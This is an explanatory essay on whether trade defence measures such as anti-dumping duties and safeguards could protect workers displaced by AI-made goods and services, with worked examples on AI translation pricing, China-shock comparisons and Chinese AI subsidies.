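# Trade defence tools as a model for protecting human livelihoods from AI-made goods and services

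## What are trade defence tools, and what would it mean to use them against AI-made output?

Trade defence measures, which American officials call trade remedies, are steps a government may take to protect domestic producers from imports that are dumped, subsidised or surging. Most are extra taxes at the border. They are exceptions to the requirement that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of world trade, charge the same duties on a product whichever member it comes from. Infant-industry protection, which shelters new producers while they learn, is a separate and older practice, but it works through the same kind of tax.

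Like steelmakers and textile workers competing with cheap imports, people whose work artificial intelligence (AI) can do more cheaply face a rival whose prices they cannot match. Adapting trade defence for them would mean taxing or limiting automated output (goods or services produced mainly by AI or machines, with little human labour per unit). This would benefit the producers of human-made output, in which human labour does most of the work that buyers pay for.

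### Import duties and who pays them

An import duty, or tariff, is a tax on bringing a product into a country. The importer pays it when the goods cross the border, as the think tank Center for American Progress explains in *Revitalizing U.S. Trade Remedy Tools for an Era of Industrial Policy*. Most duties are a percentage of the product's value, but some are a fixed sum, such as the 50 cents a ton that the US Tariff Act of 1789 charged on goods arriving in foreign ships.

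The importer is legally required to pay the duty, but the exporter can end up bearing it by cutting its price. The New York Fed's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026) gives the example of a foreign firm that sells a good for $100 to a country that sets a 25% duty. If the firm keeps its price, the importer pays $125 and the buying country bears the whole tax. If the firm fears losing customers and cuts its price to $80, the duty is $20, so the importer still pays $100 in total and the exporter bears the whole tax.

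The United States raised its average tariff from 2.4% to 9.6% in 2025, which provided a large test of who bears the cost of a tariff. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, estimate that about 90% of the increase passed into the prices American importers paid (80% to 100%, depending on the method). The New York Fed also puts the American share at nearly 90%. Freund (2026), in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, finds instead that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50%. Durante and York, in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, attribute the gap mostly to weighting. Freund weights each product by how much of it the country bought before the tariffs, and the dominant exporters, who sell the most, cut their prices by far more than small ones did. Her method does not wholly rule out that some of these apparent price cuts reflect importers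 switching to cheaper, lower-quality goods.

The Supreme Court struck down many of these tariffs in February 2026, but the ruling doesn't change the evidence on prices. Even on Freund's figures, domestic buyers paid at least half the cost. A country's own firms and households therefore largely pay for this kind of protection. How the cost would be split for AI services is harder to guess. If a few large suppliers dominated the market, Freund's result would be more relevant, though it comes from trade in goods.

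### Anti-dumping duties

In trade law, dumping means selling a product abroad below its normal value, which is usually the price the same seller charges at home. When there are no home sales, or too few to compare, the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* (the Anti-Dumping Agreement) allows as a substitute either the price in a suitable third country or the cost of production plus a reasonable amount for overheads and profit.

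The dumping margin is normal value minus the export price. In an example from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a company charges $110 for a widget at home and $100 in the United States. The margin is $10, or 10% of the export price, so the anti-dumping duty is 10%, added to any ordinary tariff.

To justify the duty, officials must find that the dumped imports are causing injury, not just that their price is low. Injury means "material" harm to a domestic industry, the threat of it, or a serious setback to founding a new one. Officials look at employment and wages as well as sales, profits and market share. The industry consists of the domestic producers of the like product, meaning one identical to the import or, if there is none, one with characteristics that closely resemble it. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether there is dumping and the independent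 International Trade Commission decides whether there is injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2020).

Cases usually start with a complaint from producers. The firms supporting it must make at least a quarter of domestic output, and more than the firms opposing it. A footnote in the Anti-Dumping Agreement acknowledges that in some countries employees or their representatives may also make or support an application. That matters for a scheme meant to protect livelihoods, because the interests of a firm and its staff can differ when the firm could automate.

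The duty may not exceed the dumping margin, and the agreement encourages governments to set it lower if a lower duty would remove the injury. The duty lapses after five years unless a review finds that dumping and injury would probably continue or return without it. It can be renewed any number of times. The United States first imposed an anti-dumping duty on Italian pressure-sensitive tape in 1977 and was still charging it in February 2020. Anti-dumping is by far the most common form of trade defence. The Congressional Research Service counts 264 measures in force worldwide in 1994 and 1,860 in 2018.

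A countervailing duty works much the same way and also requires proof of material injury to domestic producers, but it offsets a foreign government's subsidy. The WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods* define a subsidy as a financial contribution such as a grant, loan or loan guarantee.

### Safeguards and infant-industry protection

A government can impose a safeguard without alleging unfair trade. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, it may restrict imports of a product if they have increased so much that they cause or threaten "serious injury" to the domestic industry. The agreement defines this as "a significant overall impairment" in the industry's position, which is a stricter standard than material injury. The protected industry can include makers of directly competitive products as well as makers of like products. The restriction can be a higher tariff or a quota,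 and it applies to the product wherever it comes from, with an exception for small suppliers in developing countries.

Safeguards have harder terms for the country that uses them because the exporters have done nothing wrong. A safeguard lasts up to four years, and the government can extend it to eight if it is still necessary and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. The government must also try to agree compensation with the exporting countries, usually by easing trade in something else. If they cannot agree, those countries may withdraw trade benefits of equal value, although they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard followed the rules. After a safeguard ends, the government must wait before starting another, normally for three years if the first ran for three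 years, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains.

These conditions help explain why governments use anti-dumping duties more often than safeguards. In the United States, a safeguard also needs the president's approval. In 2018, the first Trump administration used safeguards to put tariffs on washing machines and solar panels.

A government uses infant-industry protection when it judges that a young industry could become competitive with practice. It shelters the industry until then, typically with an ordinary tariff, and needs no import surge or foreign wrongdoing to justify doing so. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, made the case for protecting new American manufacturers in his *Report on the Subject of Manufactures*. The idea includes no fixed end date, only the expectation that the producers will learn. The economists John Stuart Mill and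 Charles Bastable later proposed tests for whether the protection is worth its cost.

Each tool addresses a different complaint, and a single worker might have reason to make all of them. Suppose a translator is losing clients to machine translation. She could say the price is unfair because the seller charges less than the service costs to run, which is close to an anti-dumping claim. Or she could accept the price as fair and object to the speed of the change, because a trade she spent ten years learning has lost its market in two. Safeguards are meant for that kind of shock. She could also make the infant-industry argument that, with a few years' protection, she could learn to offer work that sells without it. The first claim needs evidence about the seller's prices and costs, the second about the pace of the damage, and the third about her own future productivity, which is the hardest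 to get.

### From predatory intent to price differences

Anti-dumping law began as a response to a pricing practice closer to sabotage than to simply selling at low prices. In the late nineteenth century, manufacturers protected by high tariffs could charge high prices at home and sell their surplus abroad for less. Governments sometimes approved, and in 1880 the US secretary of state urged cotton manufacturers to "sacrifice profits for a time, if necessary," to gain a footing in foreign markets. Importing countries objected, and Canada passed the first modern anti-dumping law in 1904. Irwin (2005) writes in *The Rise of US Anti-dumping Activity in Historical Perspective* that the law was aimed at American steel, and notes the irony that American steelmakers later became leading users of such laws.

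The Antidumping Act of 1916, the first American statute under that name, grew out of antitrust law. It made it illegal to sell imports at prices substantially below their market value in the exporting country, but only if the seller did so "with the intent of destroying or injuring an industry in the United States", of preventing one from starting, or of monopolising trade. Cases went to court, where violators faced triple damages and possibly prison. Hardly anyone used the law, because a plaintiff had to prove a foreign company's intent.

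Congress took a different route in the Antidumping Act of 1921, which dropped the question of intent and put officials in charge instead of judges. If the Treasury found that imports were selling below fair value and that an American industry was likely to be injured, it imposed a duty equal to the price difference rather than a punishment. Injured firms could not sue for damages under the new act, as *The 1916 Antidumping Act After Goss* points out, so the money went to the government. The act became the basis for the anti-dumping article in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that the WTO later absorbed.

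The change made protection easier to grant, though the effect took decades to appear. Irwin reports that only 7 of 146 American cases between 1934 and 1954 ended in duties, because the Treasury dismissed most of them for lack of dumping. In 1974 Congress widened the definition of dumping to cover home-market sales below average cost. In 1980 the Commerce Department took over dumping decisions from the Treasury, which lawmakers thought indifferent. By the mid-1980s almost every case reached a ruling on injury, and about half of those rulings favoured the petitioners.

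Critics at the Cato Institute argue that a price gap is poor evidence of unfairness, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to charge different prices in different places. They seem right, and the 1921 approach is hard to defend as a test of wrongdoing. Its defenders instead make the political argument that industries resist general tariff cuts less when they can count on some protection.

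Under an AI law modelled on this one, nobody would have to prove that an AI company set out to ruin illustrators, a claim that would probably be impossible to prove and in most cases untrue. But without a test of intent, unfairness would be judged by the price comparison alone, so the result would depend mostly on the choice of benchmark.

### Three situations that "protection from AI-made output" can mean

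Chen (2025) writes in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* that governments face the challenge of dealing with job losses from AI through both domestic and trade-related measures. The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse because a worker can lose the same job in different ways, but a government's powers differ considerably depending on how the job was lost.

**AI services bought from abroad.** A retailer might close its call centre and subscribe to a customer-service chatbot run by a foreign company. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* observes that AI already crosses borders inside services of this kind. The chatbot service is an import, so a border measure is possible in principle. It would need new law, because the WTO's anti-dumping and safeguard agreements cover products, and a chatbot's replies do not pass through customs.

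**Imported goods made by automated factories.** A foreign factory with very few workers sells shirts for less than domestic tailors can. Customs officers can see, count and tax the shirts, so the existing tools are most practical to use in this case, but automation alone doesn't trigger any of them. For example, a factory that covers its costs and charges the same low price at home and abroad is not dumping.

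**Domestic firms using domestic AI.** A publisher might lay off its illustrators and make its covers with an image generator built and run in the same country. Nothing is imported, so there is nothing to put a duty on. There is also no injured party under trade defence rules, because they count the publisher as the domestic industry, and it is doing well.

In this third case only a domestic tax or rule could help the illustrators, and it would have to follow the logic of trade defence without using its instruments. A domestic safeguard might be a temporary levy on automated output in an occupation that has lost work very suddenly, with the rate falling each year. Anti-dumping duties are harder to copy. They depend on comparing a seller's export price with normal value, which is based on the seller's own prices or costs. If a domestic levy instead used the cost of having a person do the work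 as its benchmark, it would penalise a firm for being efficient. Chen proposes that trade rules distinguish AI that automates work from AI that complements it, and a domestic levy would need a similar distinction.

Many real cases will fit more than one of these categories, often because a domestic firm uses a foreign AI service. Suppose a design studio replaces two illustrators, who together cost $120,000 a year, with a $6,000 foreign subscription. A 50% duty on the subscription adds $3,000 to the studio's costs, but the studio still saves $111,000 a year by replacing them. The duty applies only to the import, which is worth a small part of what the illustrators have lost. To reach the rest, a government would have to tax what the studio does at home.

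A related difficulty with goods is that a duty on shirts from an automated factory abroad protects an automated factory at home as much as a workshop of tailors. If the domestic factory can supply the market, the tailors may lose their customers anyway, and buyers will have paid more in the meantime.

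## Is losing work to AI the same problem as losing it to imports?

Workers lose much the same thing whether a foreign factory or a computer program takes over their jobs. In both cases, buyers pay less and the workers have to find another way to earn a living. A post on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research centre, makes the same comparison. "Think of AI like it's China," its author writes, because both offer goods and services more cheaply than local people can and put some of those people out of work. Americans who want tariffs on China because cheap goods put people out of work, yet welcome AI because it makes goods cheap, are being inconsistent.

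The author mentions that a government could tax any AI service until it cost as much as a person doing the same work, but says outright that the post is not an argument for such a tariff, and sees no chance of one in the United States. The author argues only that people's views on China and AI are inconsistent, and that they could fix this by changing their minds about either one.

### The factory that was a port

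Economists have made this comparison for centuries, mostly to defend imports. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, credit an early version to Henry Martyn, an English politician who in 1701 answered opponents of foreign goods by pointing to the obvious appeal of labour-saving machines.

The best-known modern version is a parable by James Ingram, an economist at North Carolina State University. Kimball (2015) reproduces Steven Landsburg's retelling of it. An entrepreneur builds a secret factory by the sea that turns grain into cars, and the cars are better and cheaper than Detroit's. Farmers are delighted with the orders for grain. Some autoworkers are dismayed, but most people accept this as part of progress. Then a reporter discovers that the factory is empty and has a dock at the back, where ships take the grain abroad and bring back cars. The public turns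 on the entrepreneur, although the cars, their prices and the autoworkers' losses have not changed.

Ingram meant this as a defence of trade. He wrote in his 1966 textbook that political boundaries "do not change the fundamental nature of trade" (quoted on the free-trade blog Cafe Hayek, 2026). Another Cafe Hayek (2026) post challenges protectionists to explain how a cargo ship differs from any other machine that turns cheap inputs into valuable outputs.

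The parable shows that the autoworkers' loss is the same whether a machine or imports replace them, but not that the loss is acceptable. It relies on readers approving of the machine and then extending that approval to imports. A reader who thinks it was unfair for the autoworkers to lose their work to the machine can use the same argument to conclude that losing it to imports is unfair too.

The French free-trade campaigner Frédéric Bastiat used the same equivalence to ridicule protectionism. In his *The Petition of the Manufacturers of Candles* (1845), the candlemakers ask parliament for a law closing every window in France to keep out the sun, which they call a foreign rival selling light at an astonishingly low price. They argue that the deputies cannot object that consumers would suffer, since the deputies ignored consumers whenever other producers asked for protection.

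Bastiat's best point concerns price. An orange from Lisbon costs half as much as one grown in Paris because the Portuguese sun provides free heat, while the Paris grower must pay for heating. He argues that if French deputies exclude the orange for being half free, they should be twice as keen to exclude sunlight, which is wholly free. By the same reasoning, as the price of AI approaches zero, its human competitors need more protection, and that protection deprives buyers of larger savings.

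### Protecting against both, or against neither

In a companion essay, *Human Labor and National Labor*, Bastiat drops the satire and writes that machine-breaking and import bans are "founded on the same doctrine". He respected his contemporary Saint-Chamans for applying the doctrine consistently and opposing both machines and imports. Bastiat took the other consistent position, opposing neither, and supported it with a calculation about hats.

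Suppose the French buy 10 million hats a year at 15 shillings each, or £7.5 million in total (his translator used English money). A machine cuts the price to 10 shillings, so buyers spend £5 million on hats and the remaining £2.5 million on shoes, books and furniture. The people who make those things gain what the hatters lost. If the cheap hats come from abroad instead, the country must still produce £5 million of something to pay for them, and buyers again have £2.5 million to spend at home. Either way, total spending on labour stays at £7.5 million and the country has extra shoes and books.

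The calculation holds only if the money that buyers save ends up paying people. That was a safe assumption in 1845, when people made the shoes and the furniture. It is less safe if AI and robots also make whatever buyers purchase with the money they save, and the case against protection from AI depends heavily on this assumption.

The Adam Smith Institute's *AI, not Tariffs, is the Future of U.S. Economic Dominance* applies the "neither" position to AI, recommending that the United States drop its tariffs and deregulate AI development. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, takes a milder version in The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026). He wants a broad safety net for people who lose their jobs, whether to robots, imports or changing tastes. This position is also consistent, and it avoids having to work out why a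 particular person lost her job.

### Whether the competition is fair

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik thinks that two losses can be equal in money and still differ morally. In *Free-Trade Blinders* (2012), he describes testing this on a class in which over 90% of the students favoured free trade. He offered to make $200 vanish from Nicholas's bank account and add $300 to John's. Few students would let him, although the class would have been $100 richer. Then he changed the story so that John earned the $300 by working harder and making better products, which drove Nicholas out of business. Everyone except Nicholas approved. Support fell when John won by outsourcing to China, where labour rights are weak, or by hiring children in Indonesia. But hardly any students would have blocked a new technology, and almost all thought it silly to ban the light bulb to save candlemakers.

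Trade differs from domestic competition, Rodrik explains in *A primer on trade and inequality*, because firms within a country compete under the same laws. A manufacturer cannot bring children into the country to work, but it can employ them abroad and import what they make. Trade can therefore undercut labour rights that workers spent generations winning. Rodrik doesn't think every difference between countries is unfair, since a low minimum wage, for example, may simply reflect low productivity.

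By this standard, a publisher that replaces its illustrators with an image generator has done nothing unfair. Its competitors may do the same, and running a machine all night breaks no labour law. This is a serious problem for any measure modelled on anti-dumping duties, which get much of their public support from the idea that the foreign seller is cheating. It matters much less for safeguards, which need no claim of unfairness. Some illustrators have a complaint about the rules, for instance if a company trained its generator on their pictures without paying them. But the natural remedy is for the company to pay them, and a tax on all automated output would be a very roundabout way to achieve that.

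The public also treats the two kinds of job loss differently, though fairness seems to be only part of the reason. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, showed more than 6,000 Americans a mock newspaper article about a garment plant and varied the reason it was closing. Stories about outsourcing raised support for import protection two to three times as much as stories about new technology or falling demand. Support was six percentage points higher when the jobs moved to Cambodia rather than France. Adding details of labour abuses abroad raised support further among Hillary Clinton's supporters but lowered it among Donald Trump's. If fairness were the whole explanation, support should have risen in both groups.

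Chaudoin and Mangini separated whether a competitor is foreign from whether it is a machine, two things that usually go together. Their respondents read about layoffs at a car plant. They leaned towards financial help for the workers when American automation was to blame, and towards tariffs when the jobs had gone abroad. Support for restrictions rose if the machines were foreign, and support for financial help rose if the jobs had moved to another state. Chaudoin and Mangini attribute this to economic nationalism. People who value national self-sufficiency hesitate to hold back an industry in which their own country leads. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, likewise finds that Americans respond to threats from technology by favouring policies against foreigners.

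Much of the distinction people make between losing work to AI and losing it to imports is about nationality. That would help a government win support for a duty on foreign AI, but it is a poor reason to take a translator's loss less seriously when the software comes from her own country. Attitudes may also be shifting. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) cites newer research in which people want governments to slow technological change and protect work, as well as compensate people who lose out.

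### What happened to employers

The China shock is what economists call the job losses that followed the rapid growth of American imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s. David Autor, the MIT economist whose research did most to document it, expects AI to affect employers differently. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative quotes him calling Chinese competition "a pure negative competitive shock" for American firms, because rivals suddenly charged less than those firms could afford to. Gardels, in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, reports Autor's view that many employers will welcome AI because it lets them produce the same things with fewer inputs, even as it displaces their staff.

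Import competition hurt furniture companies and their workers together, so a tariff that rescued a company also saved jobs. An employer that replaces workers with AI does not need rescuing and, as a later section explains, has little reason to ask for protection. Domestic tax authorities can also tax some of the extra profit from AI, whereas they could not tax a Chinese factory's profits. Both facts weaken the case for copying a border duty, and the second makes it more feasible to directly tax those who profit from AI.

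Autor's contrast fits employees better than it fits the self-employed. A freelance translator is her own firm. When clients can get a translation for almost nothing, she is in the same position as the furniture company. Prices are below what she can live on, and she has no savings on staff costs to make up for it.

### Who was exposed, and where

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026, puts American job losses from the China shock at between one and two million. Di Tella and Rodrik cite an estimate that it caused 10% of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20% counting indirect effects. Economists disagree about how important these losses were. Adam Posen, whom Chaudoin and Mangini quote, estimates that for each manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, Americans lost about 150 to similar-feeling shocks in other industries.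 The usual reply is that the national total is a poor measure of the damage, because the losses fell on a few towns where new jobs never came and some people stopped looking for work. The research largely compares places and industries that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less, so it is hard to tell how many jobs that competition created elsewhere.

To compare AI with import competition, the Economic Innovation Group looked at workers in industries where Chinese imports rose by at least 15 percentage points as a share of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. For AI, it used a measure of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help finish in half the time or less. Nobody knows what share of tasks puts a job at risk, so the group tried several thresholds.

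| | China shock | AI: at least half of tasks | AI: at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers | 5% (about 6 million) | 27% | Under 1% |
| Education | Most had a high school degree or less; 6% had an advanced degree | Most have at least a bachelor's degree; 18% have an advanced degree | Three times likelier to have an advanced degree than only a high school diploma |
| Share among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two thirds |

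These differences matter because well-paid workers got through the China shock with little damage. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their starting pay, compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost roughly nothing. Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across places. The ten local labour markets most exposed to China had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. The authors conclude that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped with the China shock. In the survey for *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers reported concern that AI would replace their job, against 29% of manual and service workers.

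If the Economic Innovation Group is right, the case for protection is weaker, since there is less reason to tax every buyer to protect people who earn more than most of them and can usually find other work. But the AI group might still be large in absolute terms. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 27% is roughly 43 million people. On the think tank's figures, 17% of those, or about 7 million, have a high school diploma or less, which is more than the entire group most exposed to China. Many of the workers exposed to AI may keep their jobs. However, the measure dates from the time of an early version of GPT-4, and AI can now do considerably more, so the narrow definition in particular looks too narrow.

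### Whether there is another job to go to

More basically, the China shock may not predict how well-paid workers will cope with AI. They did well then because they moved to industries that did not compete with Chinese imports, and 82% of Americans worked in such industries. A shoemaker in Tennessee who lost her job to a Chinese factory could still train for a hospital job, which imports did not threaten. If AI can do a large share of office work, an accountant who loses her job may find that similar occupations are shrinking too, and that AI can do her new job before she finishes retraining for it.

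The gains from cheap AI depend on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. Suppose an illustrator charges $100 for a picture and could earn $60 for the same hours in her next-best job. An AI service offers the picture for $50. She changes jobs and loses $40, the buyer saves $50, and together they are $10 better off. If the service charges $5, the buyer saves $95 and the joint gain is $55. In both cases, the joint gain is what she can earn in the other job minus the price of the AI picture.

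Now suppose nobody will pay her for anything else, so she matches the $5 price rather than earn nothing. The buyer saves $95 and she loses $95, so the two of them together gain nothing, and cheap AI has mainly moved money from her to the buyer. New customers who could not afford a $100 picture do still gain, and the example ignores any value she puts on free time.

Rodrik calculates that cutting tariffs from 40% moves about $5 between groups for every dollar the country gains, while cutting tariffs that are already at 10% or below moves more than $20. Trade therefore brings more gain relative to the income it redistributes when the price difference is large. This would favour letting AI in where it is vastly cheaper than people, but only if the people it replaces have other work to do.

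There are reasons to think they will. A post at Econlib (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 jobs move to Mexico and 1,000 others appear in exports, home building, restaurants and health care. Different people may get the new jobs, but as the post notes, this worry applies equally to automation. Lower prices can also raise demand so much that an occupation grows even as AI takes over many of its tasks. Autor expects AI to make some mid-level professionals, such as nurses, more valuable. He is more pessimistic about care work, security and food service. These jobs are hard to automate, but almost anyone can enter them, so an influx of displaced workers would push wages down. In that case, the illustrator's next-best job would still exist but might pay $30 instead of $60.

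The Economic Innovation Group doubts that AI will displace people on a huge scale soon, because data centres take years to build. That delay would help people who need time to retrain. The group adds that central banks could respond far better to a nationwide slump in spending than to the collapse of a few factory towns. This runs into the problem with Bastiat's hats, because a central bank can get people spending again but cannot make them spend the money on human work.

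According to Rodrik, one main reason people tolerate new technology is that they expect the losses to even out over time, so that everyone eventually comes out ahead. They are less tolerant of trade when it hits the same workers again and again. If AI did that to people in one occupation after another, the public would lose this reason to tolerate it, even if every company using it had followed the rules. The case for helping those workers would be much stronger than it was for factory workers in the China shock. But temporary protection would suit them badly, because it is meant to give people time to move into other work, and they would have none to move into.

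## Could AI-made output be treated as dumped?

Existing anti-dumping rules cover only goods. If a government passed a new law for AI services that copied the existing test exactly, a case would depend on the seller's prices and the injury they caused, not on whether a displaced translator could find other work.

### The test applied to a translation

The figures in this example are invented. A foreign company sells AI translation for $0.02 a word, both at home and abroad. It spends $0.015 to produce each word. Human translators in the importing country charge $0.10 a word.

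Officials begin by defining the product. If they define it as machine translation, human translators have no standing to complain because they do not make it. The translators need a ruling that AI translation and human translation are "like products", and whether they are is a hard question. We assume here that the translators get that ruling.

The export price is $0.02. Normal value is the company's home price, which is also $0.02, so the dumping margin is zero and the case ends. If officials instead used the company's cost plus, say, a 10% profit, normal value would be $0.0165, which is below the export price, so there would still be no dumping.

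Suppose the new law sets normal value at the price of human translation. The margin becomes (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.02, or 400%. A duty at that rate adds $0.08 a word and brings the AI translation up to $0.10. A customer with a 10,000-word manual pays $1,000 instead of $200.

The company behaves the same way in both versions, but changing the benchmark takes the result from no duty to one that makes the price five times as high. The human benchmark also produces awkward results. If the AI company becomes more efficient and halves its price to $0.01, the dumping margin rises to 900%. If translators cut their rates to $0.06 to keep their clients, the margin falls to 200%, so they get less protection as they get poorer. A government could avoid this by fixing the benchmark at what translators charged before AI arrived, but it would then be setting a wage for translators and could hardly claim to be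 measuring a fair price.

Injury would be the easiest part of the case to prove, since officials consider employment and wages. Causation would be harder, because the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires officials to separate the harm done by dumped imports from harm with other causes, and it lists "developments in technology" among those causes. An AI company could argue that translators lost their work because machines became able to translate, and that they would have lost it at any plausible price for machine translation, which is probably true for most translators.

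The ordinary test could still catch some AI sellers. A company that offers a cheaper subscription in a poorer country, as OpenAI did in India in 2025, may be selling abroad for less than it charges at home. But an anti-dumping duty could only raise the Indian price to the American one, which is far below the cost of hiring a person.

### Borrowing a price from another country

Officials sometimes reject a seller's home price and use a benchmark from elsewhere, mainly for non-market economies, where the state controls prices so heavily that they are a poor guide to costs. An early American case concerned golf carts from Poland in the 1970s. Poland was communist and had hardly any golfers, so there was no useful home price. The US Treasury used a Canadian manufacturer's price instead. When the Canadian firm stopped making golf carts, officials counted the labour, steel and other inputs that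 the Polish factory used and valued them at Spanish prices.

American officials still value Chinese exporters' inputs in roughly this way, using prices from a market economy at a similar level of development. This is the nearest legal precedent for judging AI by an outside benchmark. If officials can value a Polish golf cart using Spanish prices, perhaps they can price an AI translation as though a person had written it.

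But the Spanish calculation replaced only the prices of the factory's inputs, not the quantities. If the Polish factory needed only a few hours of labour per cart, it kept the benefit of that efficiency. Applied to AI, the method would count the amounts of electricity, computer chips and engineers' time the company actually used. Suppose the translation company buys electricity from a regional government at half price, $0.004 per word translated. At the full price of $0.008, its total cost would rise from $0.015 to $0.019 a word, or $0.0209 with a 10% profit. The dumping margin would be 4.5%.

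| Benchmark for the same $0.02 export price | Normal value per word | Dumping margin |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's home price | $0.02 | 0% |
| Seller's cost plus 10% profit | $0.0165 | None |
| The same, with electricity at full price | $0.0209 | 4.5% |
| Human translators' price | $0.10 | 400% |

The Canadian price is a better precedent for the translators, because it brought in another producer's wages and methods along with its prices. But the Canadian firm made golf carts in a factory, much as the Poles did, and the Treasury looked abroad because Polish prices were unreliable. An AI company's home price may be very low, but if customers and competitors set it, officials have no similar reason to reject it.

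### Selling below cost or with state support

The translators would have a stronger complaint if the AI company could charge so little only because investors or a government were covering its losses. Chinese AI companies are the obvious ones to examine. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares two models with equal scores on an index of general ability. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies usually bill), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

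By August the gap had narrowed. Asia Times gives prices per million output tokens of $15 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But customers want finished work, and models use very different numbers of tokens to produce it. AlphaSense, which sells market research tools, tested the three models on 246 financial analysis tasks. Sol and Opus both did better work than Kimi K3 and cost less per task, Sol by about 13% and Opus by about half.

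A test by Kilo, which sells software for managing AI coding agents, had the opposite result. Its budget setting, which sends work to cheaper models, completed 46.7% of tasks at an average of 22 cents an attempt, while a group of leading American models completed 65.6% at 79 cents. Each completed task therefore cost about 47 cents with the budget setting and $1.20 with the American models. Kilo and AlphaSense both have products to sell, and one tested coding while the other tested financial analysis, so neither result settles which country's AI is cheaper. In a trade case, the choice between comparing prices per token and per task would matter most when officials asked whether imports were undercutting domestic prices. On AlphaSense's figures, Kimi K3 is cheaper than its two American rivals per token but more expensive per task.

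None of this proves dumping, because a seller can charge less than its rivals and still cover its costs. Comparing home and export prices wouldn't help much either, since Chinese companies' customers at home, according to Luong, are unwilling to pay much for software, so officials would have to look at costs. WTO rules let them disregard home sales below full cost if the seller makes them in large quantities over a long period, normally a year, and at prices that won't recover its costs in a reasonable time.

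DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, shows how much this leaves open to argument. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from The Information, a technology news site. DeepSeek's gross margin was 82.9% on sales through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, so the direct cost of serving these customers was only about 17% of what they paid. Yet the company as a whole lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026.

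If officials counted only direct costs, they would find that DeepSeek was selling at a large profit. If they spread all its spending over its sales, they would find that it needed to charge about 2.5 times as much to break even, which is a dumping margin of about 150%. That margin is surely too high for the API, because some of the spending goes on other services and on research for future models. WTO rules also require officials to allow for the unusual costs of starting up. But it would be odd to leave out research spending entirely, because an AI company that never recovers it is selling below cost in an ordinary sense. A reasonable official could arrive at almost any figure between these two results.

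*China's AI competition strategy*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a deliberate effort to win market share with cheap tokens, even if profits don't follow right away. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud computing companies' power bills by as much as half, and that the Chinese government also subsidises the use of models that are already cheap. Data centres in those regions were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, so the discounts may have reached less AI work than their size suggests. A countervailing duty could offset the discounts but would leave the AI company's real efficiency untouched.

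Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run them. Thomson Reuters built a model for reviewing documents by adapting one from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Nolan. When an American firm runs a free Chinese model on computers in the United States, the export price and the home price are both zero, and officials have no sale to tax. MERICS notes that the platforms hosting these models take the profits, and those platforms may well be American.

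The gap between Chinese and American AI prices hardly matters to people who live by their work. A thousand English words are roughly 1,300 tokens, which cost about 4 cents at Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens. Using ten times as many tokens to check the work would raise the cost to 39 cents. A human translator at $0.10 a word charges $100. Companies that sell finished AI translations add other costs and a profit. But even a duty that doubled or tripled the price of Chinese AI would send most customers to American AI, and American AI companies would benefit most.

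### Unpaid training data

Some writers and artists make a different complaint, that AI prices leave out the cost of an essential input. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of human work, much of which they didn't pay for. If a furniture exporter had stolen its timber, few people would accept its accounts as a fair measure of what a chair costs. By analogy, officials could add a reasonable licence fee to an AI company's costs before calculating normal value.

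This would be fairer to the people whose work the company used, but it would not raise the price by much. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Suppose the invented translation company also paid $1.5 billion for its training data and spread the cost over a trillion words of translation. This would add $0.0015 a word, bringing the total cost to $0.0165, and the company would still make a profit at $0.02. It would have to pay $85 billion to bring its cost up to the human price of $0.10. A company pays for training data once and spreads the cost over everything it sells, so writers could receive a lot of money for it and still lose their customers.

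American copyright law has come closer than trade law to treating cheap AI output as a harm in itself. The fair use rule allows some copying without permission, and one of the four factors courts weigh is how the copying affects the market for the original work. Courts have traditionally asked whether the copy, or something very like it, replaces the original. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office argued for a broader view. It said that a model trained on romance novels might never reproduce any of them, but could generate so many new ones that human authors sold fewer books. The Office called this market dilution and acknowledged that its approach was new.

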